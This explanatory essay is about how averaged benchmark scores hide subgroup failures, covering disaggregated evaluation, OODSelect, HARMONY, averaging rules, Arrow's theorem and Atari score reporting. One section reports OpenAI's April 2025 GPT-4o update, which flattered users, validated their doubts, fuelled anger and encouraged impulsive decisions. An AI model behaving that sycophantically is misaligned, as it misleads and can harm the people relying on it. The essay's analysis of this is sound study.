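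The average is a poor guide to whether to keep trying a particular problem. In the two-part mixture, ten attempts at a randomly chosen problem have a 90% chance of solving it. If all ten fail, the problem is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and another ten attempts have less than a 2% chance of solving it.

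## Disaggregated evaluation: what splitting a score reveals

A disaggregated evaluation gives one system one test and reports each subgroup's score next to the overall score. It doesn't require data from other models or other dates. But because it measures only current scores, we can't tell from a gap between two subgroups whether their scores will rise together in the future.

In the best-known example, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. They used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and split the results by sex and skin tone. IBM's program misclassified 12.1% of all faces. Its error rate was 20.3% for women and 22.4% for people with darker skin, but 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. Splitting the results by sex alone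 or skin tone alone would have revealed a disparity but understated the highest error rate by more than a third.

The overall error rate also depended on the test's composition. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the portraits. If the four groups' error rates had stayed the same but the test set had been 5% darker-skinned women, 15% darker-skinned men, 20% lighter-skinned women and 60% lighter-skinned men, IBM's overall error would have been 5.1%.

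Buolamwini and Gebru knew which groups to compare, but in medical imaging the important groups often carry no label. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. One model they studied, which detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, had an overall AUC of 0.87 (the chance that a random image with the condition gets a higher score than a random image without it). The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, and 0.77 for patients without one. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed, so the model did worse on the patients for whom detection would have been most useful. Someone had to go through the images and mark the drains to find this difference.

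### When better models do worse

If nobody knows which group to look for, a computer can search for it. One recent attempt tests a claim about averages called accuracy-on-the-line. Researchers train many models on the same data, then test each one on held-out data from the same sources ("familiar" data) and on data from somewhere else, such as another hospital ("new" data). When the two accuracies are suitably transformed and plotted against each other, the models usually fall close to a rising straight line. Many researchers have concluded that improving familiar accuracy will also improve new accuracy, and that spurious correlations are rare in practice. A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works on familiar data but misleads on new data, such as recognising an animal by the daylight in which one camera usually photographs it.

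In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the line is often a product of averaging. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on familiar wildlife photographs. On new daylight photographs they score 60, 72 and 84, and on new night photographs 50, 40 and 30. If three quarters of the new photographs are from daylight, the averages are 57.5, 64 and 70.5. The line rises, although the model with the best average is the worst at night. (This isn't Simpson's paradox, because all three models face the same mix. The larger part simply outweighs the smaller.)

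Their method, OODSelect, looks for such subsets without any labels for the groups. "OOD" stands for "out of distribution", meaning data from a new source. The method has three steps:

1. Train many models on the familiar data, between 710 and 4,200 per data set, and measure their accuracy on held-out familiar examples.
2. Record which new examples each model gets right.
3. Choose S new examples so that accuracy on them has the lowest possible correlation, across models, with familiar accuracy.

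Nobody can try every subset, so the third step gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

corr(familiar accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ·(S − Σ s_j)²

The second term penalises a total weight that differs from S, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the working model's terms, the search collects items with negative loadings, on which a better model tends to do worse.

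Salaudeen and colleagues ran the search at many sizes on seven sets of new data. They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal, and the table gives the largest reversed subset they found in each set.

| New data | Correlation, all examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation in the subset | Rank correlation in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
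| Online comments, toxic or not | 0.98 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects in photographs | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects in sketches | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

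Smaller subsets often show stronger reversals. With 30,000 X-rays the correlation is −0.99. (For the subset of 55,000, a graph in the same paper shows −0.60 instead of −0.46.)

The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few models with extreme scores can't dominate it. Salaudeen and colleagues say that using it leaves their conclusions unchanged. That is fair for five of the seven rows, but the rank correlation is positive for the sketches and hospital 5, so the reversal in those two rows probably comes from a few unusual models.

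A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the difference in scores. In the X-ray set, the reversed subset is 77% of the images. A model that scores 2 points lower than another on those images still has the higher overall score if it scores more than about 7 points higher on the other 23%. A correlation near −1 can reflect a small but very consistent loss. For a hospital choosing a model, the size of the loss matters more than its consistency.

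### Does the search always find something?

Any search through 71,433 X-rays will turn up some on which better models failed by chance. The search used 60% of the 1,800 X-ray models, or 1,080, so each measured correlation between success on an image and a model's familiar accuracy has a standard error of about 0.03. As a rough estimate, if the true correlation were a weak 0.1 for every image, about 36 images would show a negative correlation by chance. This is far fewer than 55,000, and most of the 36 would show a positive correlation on other models.

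Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against this kind of luck by testing each subset on models that weren't used to choose it. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% for tuning it and the last 20% for the results in the table. Because many of the models are versions of the same architecture, and so aren't independent, the researchers repeated the X-ray test with whole families of architectures kept on one side of the split. The reversal weakened but remained. The search also found little in the sketches, which supports their point that a large reversed subset need not exist.

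Salaudeen and colleagues also compared OODSelect's subsets with three other kinds. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and subsets of the images that looked least like the training data broadly kept it too. Subsets of the examples that models got wrong most often usually had correlations near zero, which Salaudeen and colleagues take as evidence that OODSelect finds more than generally difficult or mislabelled cases. The difference between these hardest examples and OODSelect's subsets is large for the X-rays and comments but nearly disappears for the photographs of objects. The 800 hardest photographs have a correlation of −0.23, against −0.33 for the 800 that OODSelect chose, and each figure has a standard error of about 0.17.

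The comparison with the hardest examples doesn't fully rule out wrong labels either. In a task with two classes, a model that is right on a share p of correctly labelled images will agree with the label on a share 1 − p of similar but mislabelled ones, so better models score worse on mislabelled images, in a perfect inverse line, even if they use no shortcut. The examples that nearly every model fails show no such pattern, because a score close to zero for all models can't correlate with anything. Plain labelling mistakes would have to be very common to explain a subset of 55,000 X-rays. But the X-ray collections also follow different annotation guidelines, and a model that has learned one hospital's conventions well may disagree more often with another's. We could learn a lot about which explanation is right if a doctor relabelled a few hundred of the selected images.

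The test on new models also doesn't show whether the finding holds for new images. OODSelect returns a list of particular X-rays, and applying the finding to next year's patients requires some description of what those X-rays have in common. Salaudeen and colleagues found modest differences. For example, a label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. They also asked language and vision models to describe the selected photographs, and got phrases such as "frost" and "motion blur", but they concede that this method gave inconsistent results. Subsets of different sizes overlap more than random ones would, which shows that the search is stable. But the same search on the same models should keep finding the same images, so the overlap doesn't show that the images form a natural group.

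The subsets are also hard only for some models. General vision-language models, not trained specifically for these tasks, showed positive correlations on the selected examples, from 0.62 for the photographs to 1.00 for the tumour slides. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness, because such a model may have trained on both kinds of data or on neither.

The average over all new data is still the right basis for choosing a model if future cases arrive in the same mix. But given this result, we can't infer from a rising line that scores rise on every large part of the new data.

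### HARMONY and the spread within a benchmark

A long list of subgroup scores is hard to compare between benchmarks, and HARMONY, the evenness measure from the opening section, compresses it into one number. Uzunoğlu and colleagues compute it in three steps. With w_g for a subgroup's share, s_g for its score and S for the overall average, they first measure how close each subgroup is to the average:

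K_g = exp(−((s_g − S)/b)²)

The bandwidth b sets what counts as close. It is 1.48 times the median distance of the subgroup scores from their own median, but never less than 2 points. They then turn share and closeness into proportions that add up to one,

p_g = w_g·K_g / Σ w_h·K_h

and take the entropy of these proportions, divided by its maximum for k subgroups:

H = −(1/log k) · Σ p_g·log p_g

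If all k proportions are equal, H is 1. If one subgroup has all the weight, H is 0.

Four equal-sized subgroups that score 80, 80, 80 and 20 have an average of 65. Their median distance from the median is zero, so b is 2 points. The three scores of 80 are 15 points from the average and the score of 20 is 45 points away, so its K is tiny compared with theirs. The proportions are therefore one third, one third, one third and almost zero, and H = log 3 / log 4 = 0.79.

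If the weak subgroup scores 70 instead of 20, H is still 0.79, which again shows that HARMONY doesn't reflect the size of the gaps. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say that HARMONY complements the subgroup scores and doesn't replace them.

They tested models from five families (Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, Phi-3 and OLMo 2). For each benchmark they report the mean and variance of H over the models, and prefer benchmarks with a high mean and a low variance. Benchmarks with a higher mean tend to have a lower variance (r = −0.79), although part of this may be automatic, since H can't exceed 1 and has less room to vary near the top. Larger models had more even results in the Gemma and OLMo families but less even results in the Qwen and Llama families, so size alone doesn't predict evenness. In two OLMo 2 models, H dipped early in training and then rose steadily while overall accuracy improved only slightly,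 so the nearly flat average concealed a change in how performance was distributed.

The groups depend on the tested model's own predictions, so each model gets different ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with fixed groups based on the meaning of the questions. The two versions of H correlated at 0.90 but differed by 0.11 on average. That is large compared with the differences in H between some models. On a test of following instructions, Qwen3-8B scored 80.1 with an H of 0.80, and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 76.3 with an H of 0.82.

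### Similar averages, different profiles

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* measures its profile gaps with BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks that a language model has sorted by subject, skill and cultural setting. The paper tests 15 open models on about 33,000 English questions and compares pairs whose overall accuracies differ by at most 5 points. In the median pair, the overall gap was 1.2 points, while the profile gap was 4.7 points across subjects and 5.0 across skills. The largest profile gap across subjects was 8.5 points.

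If two models have the same overall score and a profile gap of 4.7 points, one might be about 5 points ahead in half of the subjects and 5 behind in the others, which is enough to affect which model someone chooses. In 29.5% of all pairs of models, the model that scored higher on science questions scored lower on questions about art and sport.

Chance can't easily explain gaps this large here. Six broad subjects would have about 5,500 questions each, so two equally good models scoring near 60% would differ by an average of at most about 0.7 points per subject. With only 150 questions per subject, the same two models could show a profile gap of 4.5 points, so readers need to know how many questions each category has before interpreting a profile gap.

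The categories also show that about 65% of the English questions in BenchHub fall outside their benchmarks' stated subjects. The subject mix can also differ between versions of the same benchmark. MMLU in English leans towards the humanities and social sciences, but 76% of its Korean counterpart concerns science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The difference between a model's English and Korean scores therefore compares subject mixes as well as languages.

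BenchHub tests how much the subject mix matters by drawing 100 test sets of 1,000 questions under each of four sampling schemes, one of which uses the subject mix of Chatbot Arena. In English, a model's average accuracy differed between schemes by 3.4 points on average and by 5 at most. BenchHub also reports significant differences in rank in about half of its comparisons, but the size of the shift is more informative, because with enough simulated test sets almost any difference becomes significant. The same two Qwen3 models took the top two places in the general test and in a test built for a legal chatbot, but in the opposite order. Someone choosing a model for that chatbot could have used the general average to make a good shortlist, but might have picked the wrong model from it.

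### Errors that cancel

The subgroup scores so far have been success rates. When we instead average a quantity that can be too high or too low, errors in opposite directions can cancel, so the average can be exactly right even if the value for every subgroup is wrong.

Several companies now sell simulated survey respondents, language models that answer questions in the role of, say, a 60-year-old tenant. Researchers usually check them by comparing their overall answers with those from a human survey. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) point out that the simulated sample can match the population's mean and still misrepresent every subgroup. Suppose 70% of younger people and 30% of older people support a policy, and the two groups are equally large. If the simulation gives 55% and 45%,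 its average matches the true average of 50%, but it is off by 15 points for each group.

With e_g for the error in subgroup g, the relation between the overall error and the errors in the parts is

|Σ w_g·e_g| ≤ Σ w_g·|e_g| ≤ max |e_g|

The error of the mean can never exceed the error in the worst subgroup. Kutzner and colleagues make the testable prediction that overall accuracy will overstate accuracy in the worst subgroup, but when accuracy is measured by errors in means, the inequality already guarantees that overall accuracy can't be lower. They also predict that the difference will grow where the model's training data contain less about a group, which the inequality doesn't settle.

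They suggest three reasons for these errors. A model may have learned the overall result from published polls without learning how groups differ. Its training data contain little from some groups, such as older people and people on low incomes. And models trained to be helpful are bad at imitating someone who doesn't know that an option exists or can't manage the paperwork, so they will tend to overestimate how many people take up the option.

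An electricity supplier might use a simulation to predict whether a cheaper night tariff will make people charge their cars later. The simulation might predict the total shift correctly but exaggerate it for tenants without a private charging point, who can't easily change when they charge. The supplier could then introduce a tariff that mostly benefits households with a driveway.

A model can match every subgroup's mean and still misrepresent disagreement within a subgroup. Kutzner and colleagues report that models consistently produce too little variation, so a minority opinion within a group shrinks or disappears. They therefore ask researchers to compare both the mean and the spread of answers within each subgroup.

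Their paper proposes a framework and has no new data, so it shows how errors can cancel but not how often they do. The evidence they cite does suggest that simulated answers need correction. Krsteski and colleagues (2026) found that simulated answers alone left a bias of 24 to 86% in population estimates, and that a correction based on a small human sample reduced it to below 5%. The correction has to use people from each subgroup, or it may fix the overall estimate and leave the subgroup errors unchanged.

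### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began to withdraw the update three days later. In May, it published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a rare description of the signals a company had when it decided to release a model.

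The aggregate signals for OpenAI's update looked good. The standard offline evaluations, including those that tested the model's behaviour, gave generally good results. In A/B tests, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. But a few expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update based on the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision.

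The training had a similar weakness. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Part of the problem may have been a harmed minority hidden in a satisfied majority. Flattery probably does little damage in a conversation about a birthday speech and a lot in one about stopping medication. But OpenAI's account gives no results by topic or type of user, and splitting the approval ratings might not have revealed the harm. Someone who wants to hear that a rash decision is brave may give the answer a thumbs-up, so the most harmful conversations could have had high ratings too. A disaggregated evaluation can only find differences in the quantity it measures. OpenAI needed a separate score for sycophancy, and has since said that it will include one in its release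 process.

The testers' doubts were harder to use than they seem in hindsight. A few experts will often feel uneasy about a model that turns out fine, and a company that always trusted them over thousands of users would also make mistakes. But these doubts concerned something that no other signal measured, which was a good reason to investigate before the release.

### Small groups and many comparisons

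Splitting a score makes the score for each subgroup less certain. For a score near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ±2 points with 2,500 items, ±5 with 400, ±10 with 100 and ±18 with 30. Kutzner and colleagues warn that a subgroup with 30 human respondents can't support a strong claim in either direction. The simulated survey above was wrong by 15 points in each group, an error that a sample of 30 could easily miss.

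The lowest-scoring subgroup in a long list tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a test has 20 subgroups with 100 items each, and the model's true success rate is 60% in all of them. The standard error of each score is 4.9 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 scores will be about 51% and the highest about 69%, an 18-point gap due to chance alone. Testing each subgroup for a difference from 60% at the usual 5% level would carry a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

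A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss, which is a bad tradeoff when the subgroup is small and the possible harm is large. Retesting only the suspicious subgroup with new items is often better. In the example, the worst score would most likely return to around 60 on a second set of 100 items.

When new items aren't available, the evaluator can pull each subgroup's score towards the average, by more if the score is noisy. With τ for the standard deviation of the true subgroup scores and σ for the standard error of the measured one, the adjusted score is

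S + (s_g − S) · τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If subgroups' true scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points around an overall average of 60, adjusting a measured score of 50 on 100 items toward that average gives about 55. This adjustment reduces the typical error across all subgroups, but it makes a subgroup whose true score is 50 look better than it is. An evaluator who worries mainly about overlooking harm should therefore also publish the unadjusted score and its margin of error.

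*Gender Shades* shows why evaluators should cross attributes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four attributes with five values each produce 625 combinations, so a test with 10,000 items averages only 16 per combination. Kutzner and colleagues recommend crossing only the two or three attributes that matter most for the decision, and choosing them before anyone sees the results. They also prefer groups defined by what people can do. For the electricity tariff, access to a private charging point is probably more informative than age or sex.

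Fixing the groups in advance prevents evaluators from searching for a striking result, but it would have missed the chest drains unless someone had already thought of them. A search such as OODSelect can find unexpected groups, but its findings then need an independent test. If the search yields a rule that can classify new cases, an evaluator can combine the two approaches by searching one half of the data, writing down the rule, and measuring the gap on the other half.

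Errors in group labels usually make the groups' scores look more alike. BenchHub's classifier assigns the right subject to about 87% of questions in its validation set. If two equal-sized subjects have true scores of 80 and 40, and 13% of the questions in each are mislabelled as the other, the reported scores are 74.8 and 45.2. The gap shrinks from 40 points to less than 30, so when labels are imprecise, a small reported difference is weak evidence that the true difference is small.

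## Comparisons of averaging rules: when the formula picks the winner

Different ways of averaging the same table of scores can rank different models first. Researchers test for this by applying several averaging rules to the same scores and comparing the rankings, so any difference in order comes from the rule. The comparison shows whether the choice of rule matters, but not which rule is right, because that depends on what the average is for.

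Suppose model A scores 90, 50 and 10 on three subtasks, and model B scores 60, 45 and 40. Two weaker models, C and D, appear only in the last row. C scores 10, 10 and 20, and D scores 5, 5 and 30.

| Rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50.0 | 48.3 | A |
| Geometric mean | 35.6 | 47.6 | B |
| Median | 50 | 45 | A |
| Lowest score | 10 | 40 | B |
| Mean rank, A and B only (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.67 | A |
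| Mean rank, with C and D added | 2.00 | 1.67 | B |

The rules give different winners only because the two profiles cross, with A ahead on some subtasks and B ahead on others. If A had scored higher than B on all three subtasks, it would have won in every row. When the subtask scores share a strong common factor, crossings are rarer and smaller, so the choice of formula matters less.

### What each rule treats as equal

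Under the arithmetic mean, a point counts the same on every subtask and at every score level. B is 30 points behind A on the first subtask and 30 ahead on the third. These differences cancel, so A wins because of its 5-point lead on the second.

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so equal ratios count equally. A's 90 is 1.5 times B's 60, but B's 40 is four times A's 10. Low scores therefore matter a great deal, and a single zero makes the mean zero. If A's score on the third subtask rose from 1% to 2%, its geometric mean would rise by as much as if its score on the first had doubled.

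Switching from scores to error rates can also reverse the geometric mean's ranking. A's error rates are 10, 50 and 90, and B's are 40, 55 and 60. Their geometric means are 35.6 and 50.9, so A now looks better. The arithmetic mean ranks A and B the same way in both cases, because the mean error is always 100 minus the mean score.

The usual argument for the geometric mean comes from computer engineering, where people report a machine's speed on each program relative to a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warn that arithmetic means of these ratios lead to mistaken conclusions, and recommend the geometric mean. Dividing our scores by a reference model's scores shows why. With A as the reference, A's ratios are all 1 and B's are 0.67, 0.9 and 4, which average 1.86, so B wins. With C as the reference, A averages 4.83 and B 4.17, so A wins. The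 geometric mean of B's ratios is 1.34 times A's whichever model is the reference.

But the geometric mean isn't proportional to anything a user experiences. A computer that needs 1 second for one program and 1,000 seconds for another has the same geometric mean as one that needs 10 and 100, although it takes about nine times as long to run both. Similarly, a company that receives equal numbers of the three kinds of request will get more right answers from A.

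### Normalising and grouping

Benchmark designers often normalise scores to correct for lucky guesses, which are worth 50% on yes/no questions but only 25% on four-option ones. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, who compare text collections for training models in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, rescale each score s with chance level b to

(s − b) / (1 − b)

Subtracting b lowers every model's score equally, so it can't change a ranking by arithmetic mean. The division can change the ranking, because it widens the gaps between models on tasks where guesses are often right. If our first subtask had only yes/no questions, A's 90 would become 80 and B's 60 would become 20. A's lead in the mean would grow from 1.7 to 11.7 points.

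Moving the zero point also changes the relative size of an improvement. Alrashed and Orabona's best Arabic collection raised the normalised average from 0.154 to 0.161, which they report as a relative gain of 4.5%. If every task had four options, this would equal a rise in plain accuracy from 36.6% to 37.1%, a relative gain of 1.4%.

They then average the tasks within each category before averaging the categories, so that a category with many tasks doesn't dominate. This replaces one arbitrary weighting with another, because someone has to choose the categories. If our first two subtasks form one category and the third forms another, A averages 40 and B 46.3. If the last two are grouped instead, A averages 60 and B 51.3.

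Another form of normalisation measures how much of a baseline's error a model removes. The relative error reduction is (e₀ − e)/e₀, where e₀ is the baseline's error rate and e is the model's. Šuppa, Ridzik and colleagues (2025) report it next to the plain average in *skLEP*, a benchmark of nine Slovak language tasks. They argue that a one-point gain matters more on a task where models score above 95 than on one where they score around 75, because it removes a much larger share of the remaining errors.

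The two measures put the same models in different orders:

| Model | Plain average | Average error reduction |
|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTaV3 Base | 85.17 | +6.43% |
| SlovakBERT (the baseline) | 83.95 | 0 |
| DeBERTaV3 Large | 83.95 | −10.22% |
| XLM-R Large | 83.36 | −11.90% |
| XLM-R Base | 82.30 | −7.58% |

XLM-R Large beats XLM-R Base on six of the nine tasks and on the plain average, but does worse on average error reduction relative to SlovakBERT because of one task, sentiment analysis. XLM-R Large scores 94.66 on that task against SlovakBERT's 97.63, so it makes 2.25 times as many errors, which counts as a reduction of −125%. Without sentiment analysis, XLM-R Large would average +2.3% and XLM-R Base −8.9%. The two XLM-R models differ on that task by about 32 of 1,042 customer reviews.

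Error reduction also depends on the baseline. Each task's weight is inversely proportional to the baseline's error, so the task where the baseline does best counts most. In our example, A wins if the baseline is A or B, but B wins by 10% to 0% if the baseline scores 20, 20 and 60.

### Ranks and irrelevant models

Averaging ranks avoids the problem of units because it uses only the models' order on each subtask, so accuracy and running time can go into the same average. But a lead of 5 points counts as much as a lead of 50, and the result depends on which other models are in the table.

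B beats both C and D on every subtask, so including C and D is no reason to judge A and B differently. But on the third subtask, C and D both score between B and A, which pushes A from second place to fourth and moves B into the lead in mean rank.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in HELM, a framework that records several metrics for each model. Using HELM's results for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, they averaged the models' ranks on accuracy, running time and answer length. Among 15 models tested on high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, reversed that order. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's rank on running time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

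HELM's own summary, the mean win rate, is the average share of other models that a model beats. It produces the same order as the mean rank and so has the same weakness. (Both are forms of the Borda count, which also describes what reward models learn from pooled human preferences.)

### Arrow's conditions

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some defect of this kind. If we treat subtasks or metrics as voters and models as candidates, his conditions are:

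- **Any input.** The rule gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- **A coherent result.** The result is a complete ranking without cycles.
- **Unanimity.** If A ranks above B on every subtask, A ranks above B overall.
- **No dictator.** No single subtask always determines the overall order.
- **Independence.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how those two compare on each subtask.

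With at least three models and two subtasks, no rule meets all five.

The mean rank violates independence. Pairwise majority, which ranks A above B if A scores higher on more subtasks, satisfies independence but can produce cycles. Suppose a model E scores 50, 55 and 20 on the three subtasks. Then A beats B on two subtasks, B beats E on two, and E beats A on two, so there is no overall winner, even though E has a lower arithmetic mean than either A or B.

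Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle of this kind on MMLU's formal logic questions, where GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4. They found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects, but they searched many combinations of three models and three metrics in each, so the result doesn't show that cycles are common.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use only the order of the models on each subtask. Arithmetic and geometric means also use the sizes of the scores, and adding a model never changes how they order A and B. The same is true of weighted sums from item response models, as long as nobody refits the weights. These rules avoid the problem by assuming that differences or ratios on separate subtasks are comparable. That assumption may be defensible for three percentages of correct answers, but it makes little sense for a percentage, a number of seconds and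 a number of bytes.

In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks with many tasks and reported a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the models' order differs between tasks, the more easily an irrelevant change can alter the overall ranking. In our example, no weaker model could have changed the order of A and B if A had also beaten B on the third subtask. Adding unusual subtasks to broaden a benchmark therefore makes its overall ranking less stable.

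### When consistent rankings exist

Gordienko and colleagues drop Arrow's demand that the rule must handle any input, since real metrics don't order models in arbitrary ways. They examine three restrictions on the rankings, each of which guarantees that pairwise majority has no cycles and meets Arrow's other conditions. (For the first two, the number of metrics must be odd.)

Rankings are *single-peaked* if we can arrange the models in a line so that, in each metric's ranking, models place lower the further they are from the top model on either side. On MMLU's questions about human ageing, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. With the June version in the middle, all three rankings are single-peaked, and the June version beats each of the other models on two of the three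 metrics.

Rankings are *group-separable* if we can split every set of three or more models into two groups so that, on each subtask, one group ranks entirely above the other. The group on top can differ between subtasks. The rankings of A, B, C and D meet this condition because A is above the other three on the first two subtasks and below them on the third, and B is always above C and D. Pairwise majority therefore gives a consistent ranking, with A ahead of B whether or not C and D are included.

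The third restriction is near-consensus, which means that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

To see how often these restrictions hold, Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 sets of models with 42 sets of metrics from HELM. For 46.5% of the 3,486 combinations, at least one restriction held on all 57 subjects. Single-peakedness held on all 57 subjects for 99% of the combinations that used only accuracy metrics, but for only 33% of those that included time or length. The 99% is unsurprising because the four accuracy metrics all check, in slightly different ways, whether an answer matches the right one, so their results could hardly differ.

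The restrictions guarantee a consistent ranking, but one often exists without them. The researchers also tested PMLB and OpenML, two collections of data sets for simpler classifiers. The percentages below refer to single subjects or data sets.

| Benchmark and metrics | At least one restriction holds | Majority ranking is consistent | One model beats every other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU: accuracy, time, length | 65% | 81% | 84% |
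| PMLB: accuracy, two kinds of robustness | 27% | 81% | 95% |
| OpenML: accuracy, training time, test time | 5% | 50% | 76% |

So someone who needs only the best model can get an answer more often than someone who needs a full ranking. If no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues suggest taking the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. The user can then choose from this group by whichever metric matters most.

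These figures are probably optimistic for a large leaderboard. Most of the 83 sets contained three to five models, and small sets are more likely to be single-peaked by chance. Three random rankings of three models are single-peaked 78% of the time. With nine models and three metrics, 23% of the HELM cases were single-peaked, compared with 0.004% expected by chance. The guarantees also apply only within one subject, so they don't cover the further rule needed to combine the 57 subject rankings.

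A consistent ranking can also rest on trivial differences. In the human ageing example, the November version of GPT-4 answered 85.7% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 76.2%. Pairwise majority still ranks GPT-3.5 higher because it was 0.09 seconds faster and its answers were about a hundredth of a byte shorter on average, advantages that few users would accept in exchange for losing 9.5 points of accuracy.

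### The Atari reanalysis

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into the problem earlier because they test their algorithms on Atari games, each with its own scoring system. They usually rescale the scores so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. This scale has no upper limit, so a few games can dominate the mean. If an agent scores 0.5 on 25 games and 50 on one more, its mean is 2.4, more than twice the human level, even though it scores half the human level on 25 of the 26 games.

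Many researchers therefore switched to the median, which has the opposite fault, since an agent could score zero on almost half of the games without lowering its median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) adds that developers can get a high median and a poor mean by tuning an algorithm for the games where its scores are near the median.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that the median is also very noisy. They trained five published algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games, then repeatedly drew small samples of runs to imitate a typical paper. Comparing medians reliably took about 50 to 100 runs per game, but most papers had used three or five. An algorithm called OTR had a higher published median than one called DER, but the reanalysis suggested that DER may be better. Another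 algorithm, CURL, had seemed better than DER largely because its developers reported the best score from training instead of the final one.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. It is less sensitive than the mean to games with extreme scores and needs fewer runs than the median. The three rules can disagree about the same agents. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports all three, with 95% confidence intervals, for the agent IMPALA and a variant of it on 56 games.

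| Rule | IMPALA | IMPALA-Macro (the variant) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.55 (16.07–17.07) | 18.01 (17.88–18.15) |
| Median | 2.33 (2.30–2.37) | 2.36 (2.22–2.45) |
| Interquartile mean | 3.17 (3.08–3.23) | 2.69 (2.66–2.71) |

The variant is clearly ahead on the mean, clearly behind on the interquartile mean, and practically tied on the median. The intervals do not overlap on either mean, so noise is unlikely to explain the disagreement, although Agarwal and colleagues found that such intervals are too narrow with only three runs per game, the number used here. More likely, the variant does better on a few games with huge scores and worse on ordinary ones.

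The interquartile mean can hide failure in weak subgroups because it drops the lowest quarter of an agent's runs. If those runs all come from the same few games, the agent could fail at those games completely without changing the result.

### How people report results now

Atari research now often uses the interquartile mean as its main summary score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports it with confidence intervals, after averaging the modified versions of each game so that games with more versions don't count for more. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) adds a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of runs above each score. The profile shows failures that the interquartile mean leaves out, but not which games they occurred in. The number of runs per game has changed less than the formulas,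 and is still five in this November 2026 paper.

The arithmetic mean remains the usual choice for language models, according to Gordienko and colleagues, but some evaluators now check their conclusions under a second rule. Sassella, Chizzola and colleagues (2026) combined their results both by score and by rank in *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian & International Open-source LLMs*. Under both rules, EngGPT2-16B-A3B came out ahead of four other Italian models and behind GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-8B. These comparisons are more trustworthy than one that holds under only one formula.

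Some benchmarks publish no overall score. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025) describes CALAMITA, which brought together more than 80 contributors to test four models on 22 challenges with 95 subtasks. The organisers encouraged metrics suited to each task so that nobody would have to reduce performance to one average, and they decline to name a winner. This suits their aim of finding out what the models do well and badly in Italian. A company choosing one of the four still needs to decide how much each subtask matters, but it can weight the published results to match its own work.

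## Training experiments: what happened to subgroups when the mean was optimised

In a training experiment, researchers start from the same model and data, change the objective, and measure each subgroup, whereas finished models differ in size, data and developer as well as in their averages.

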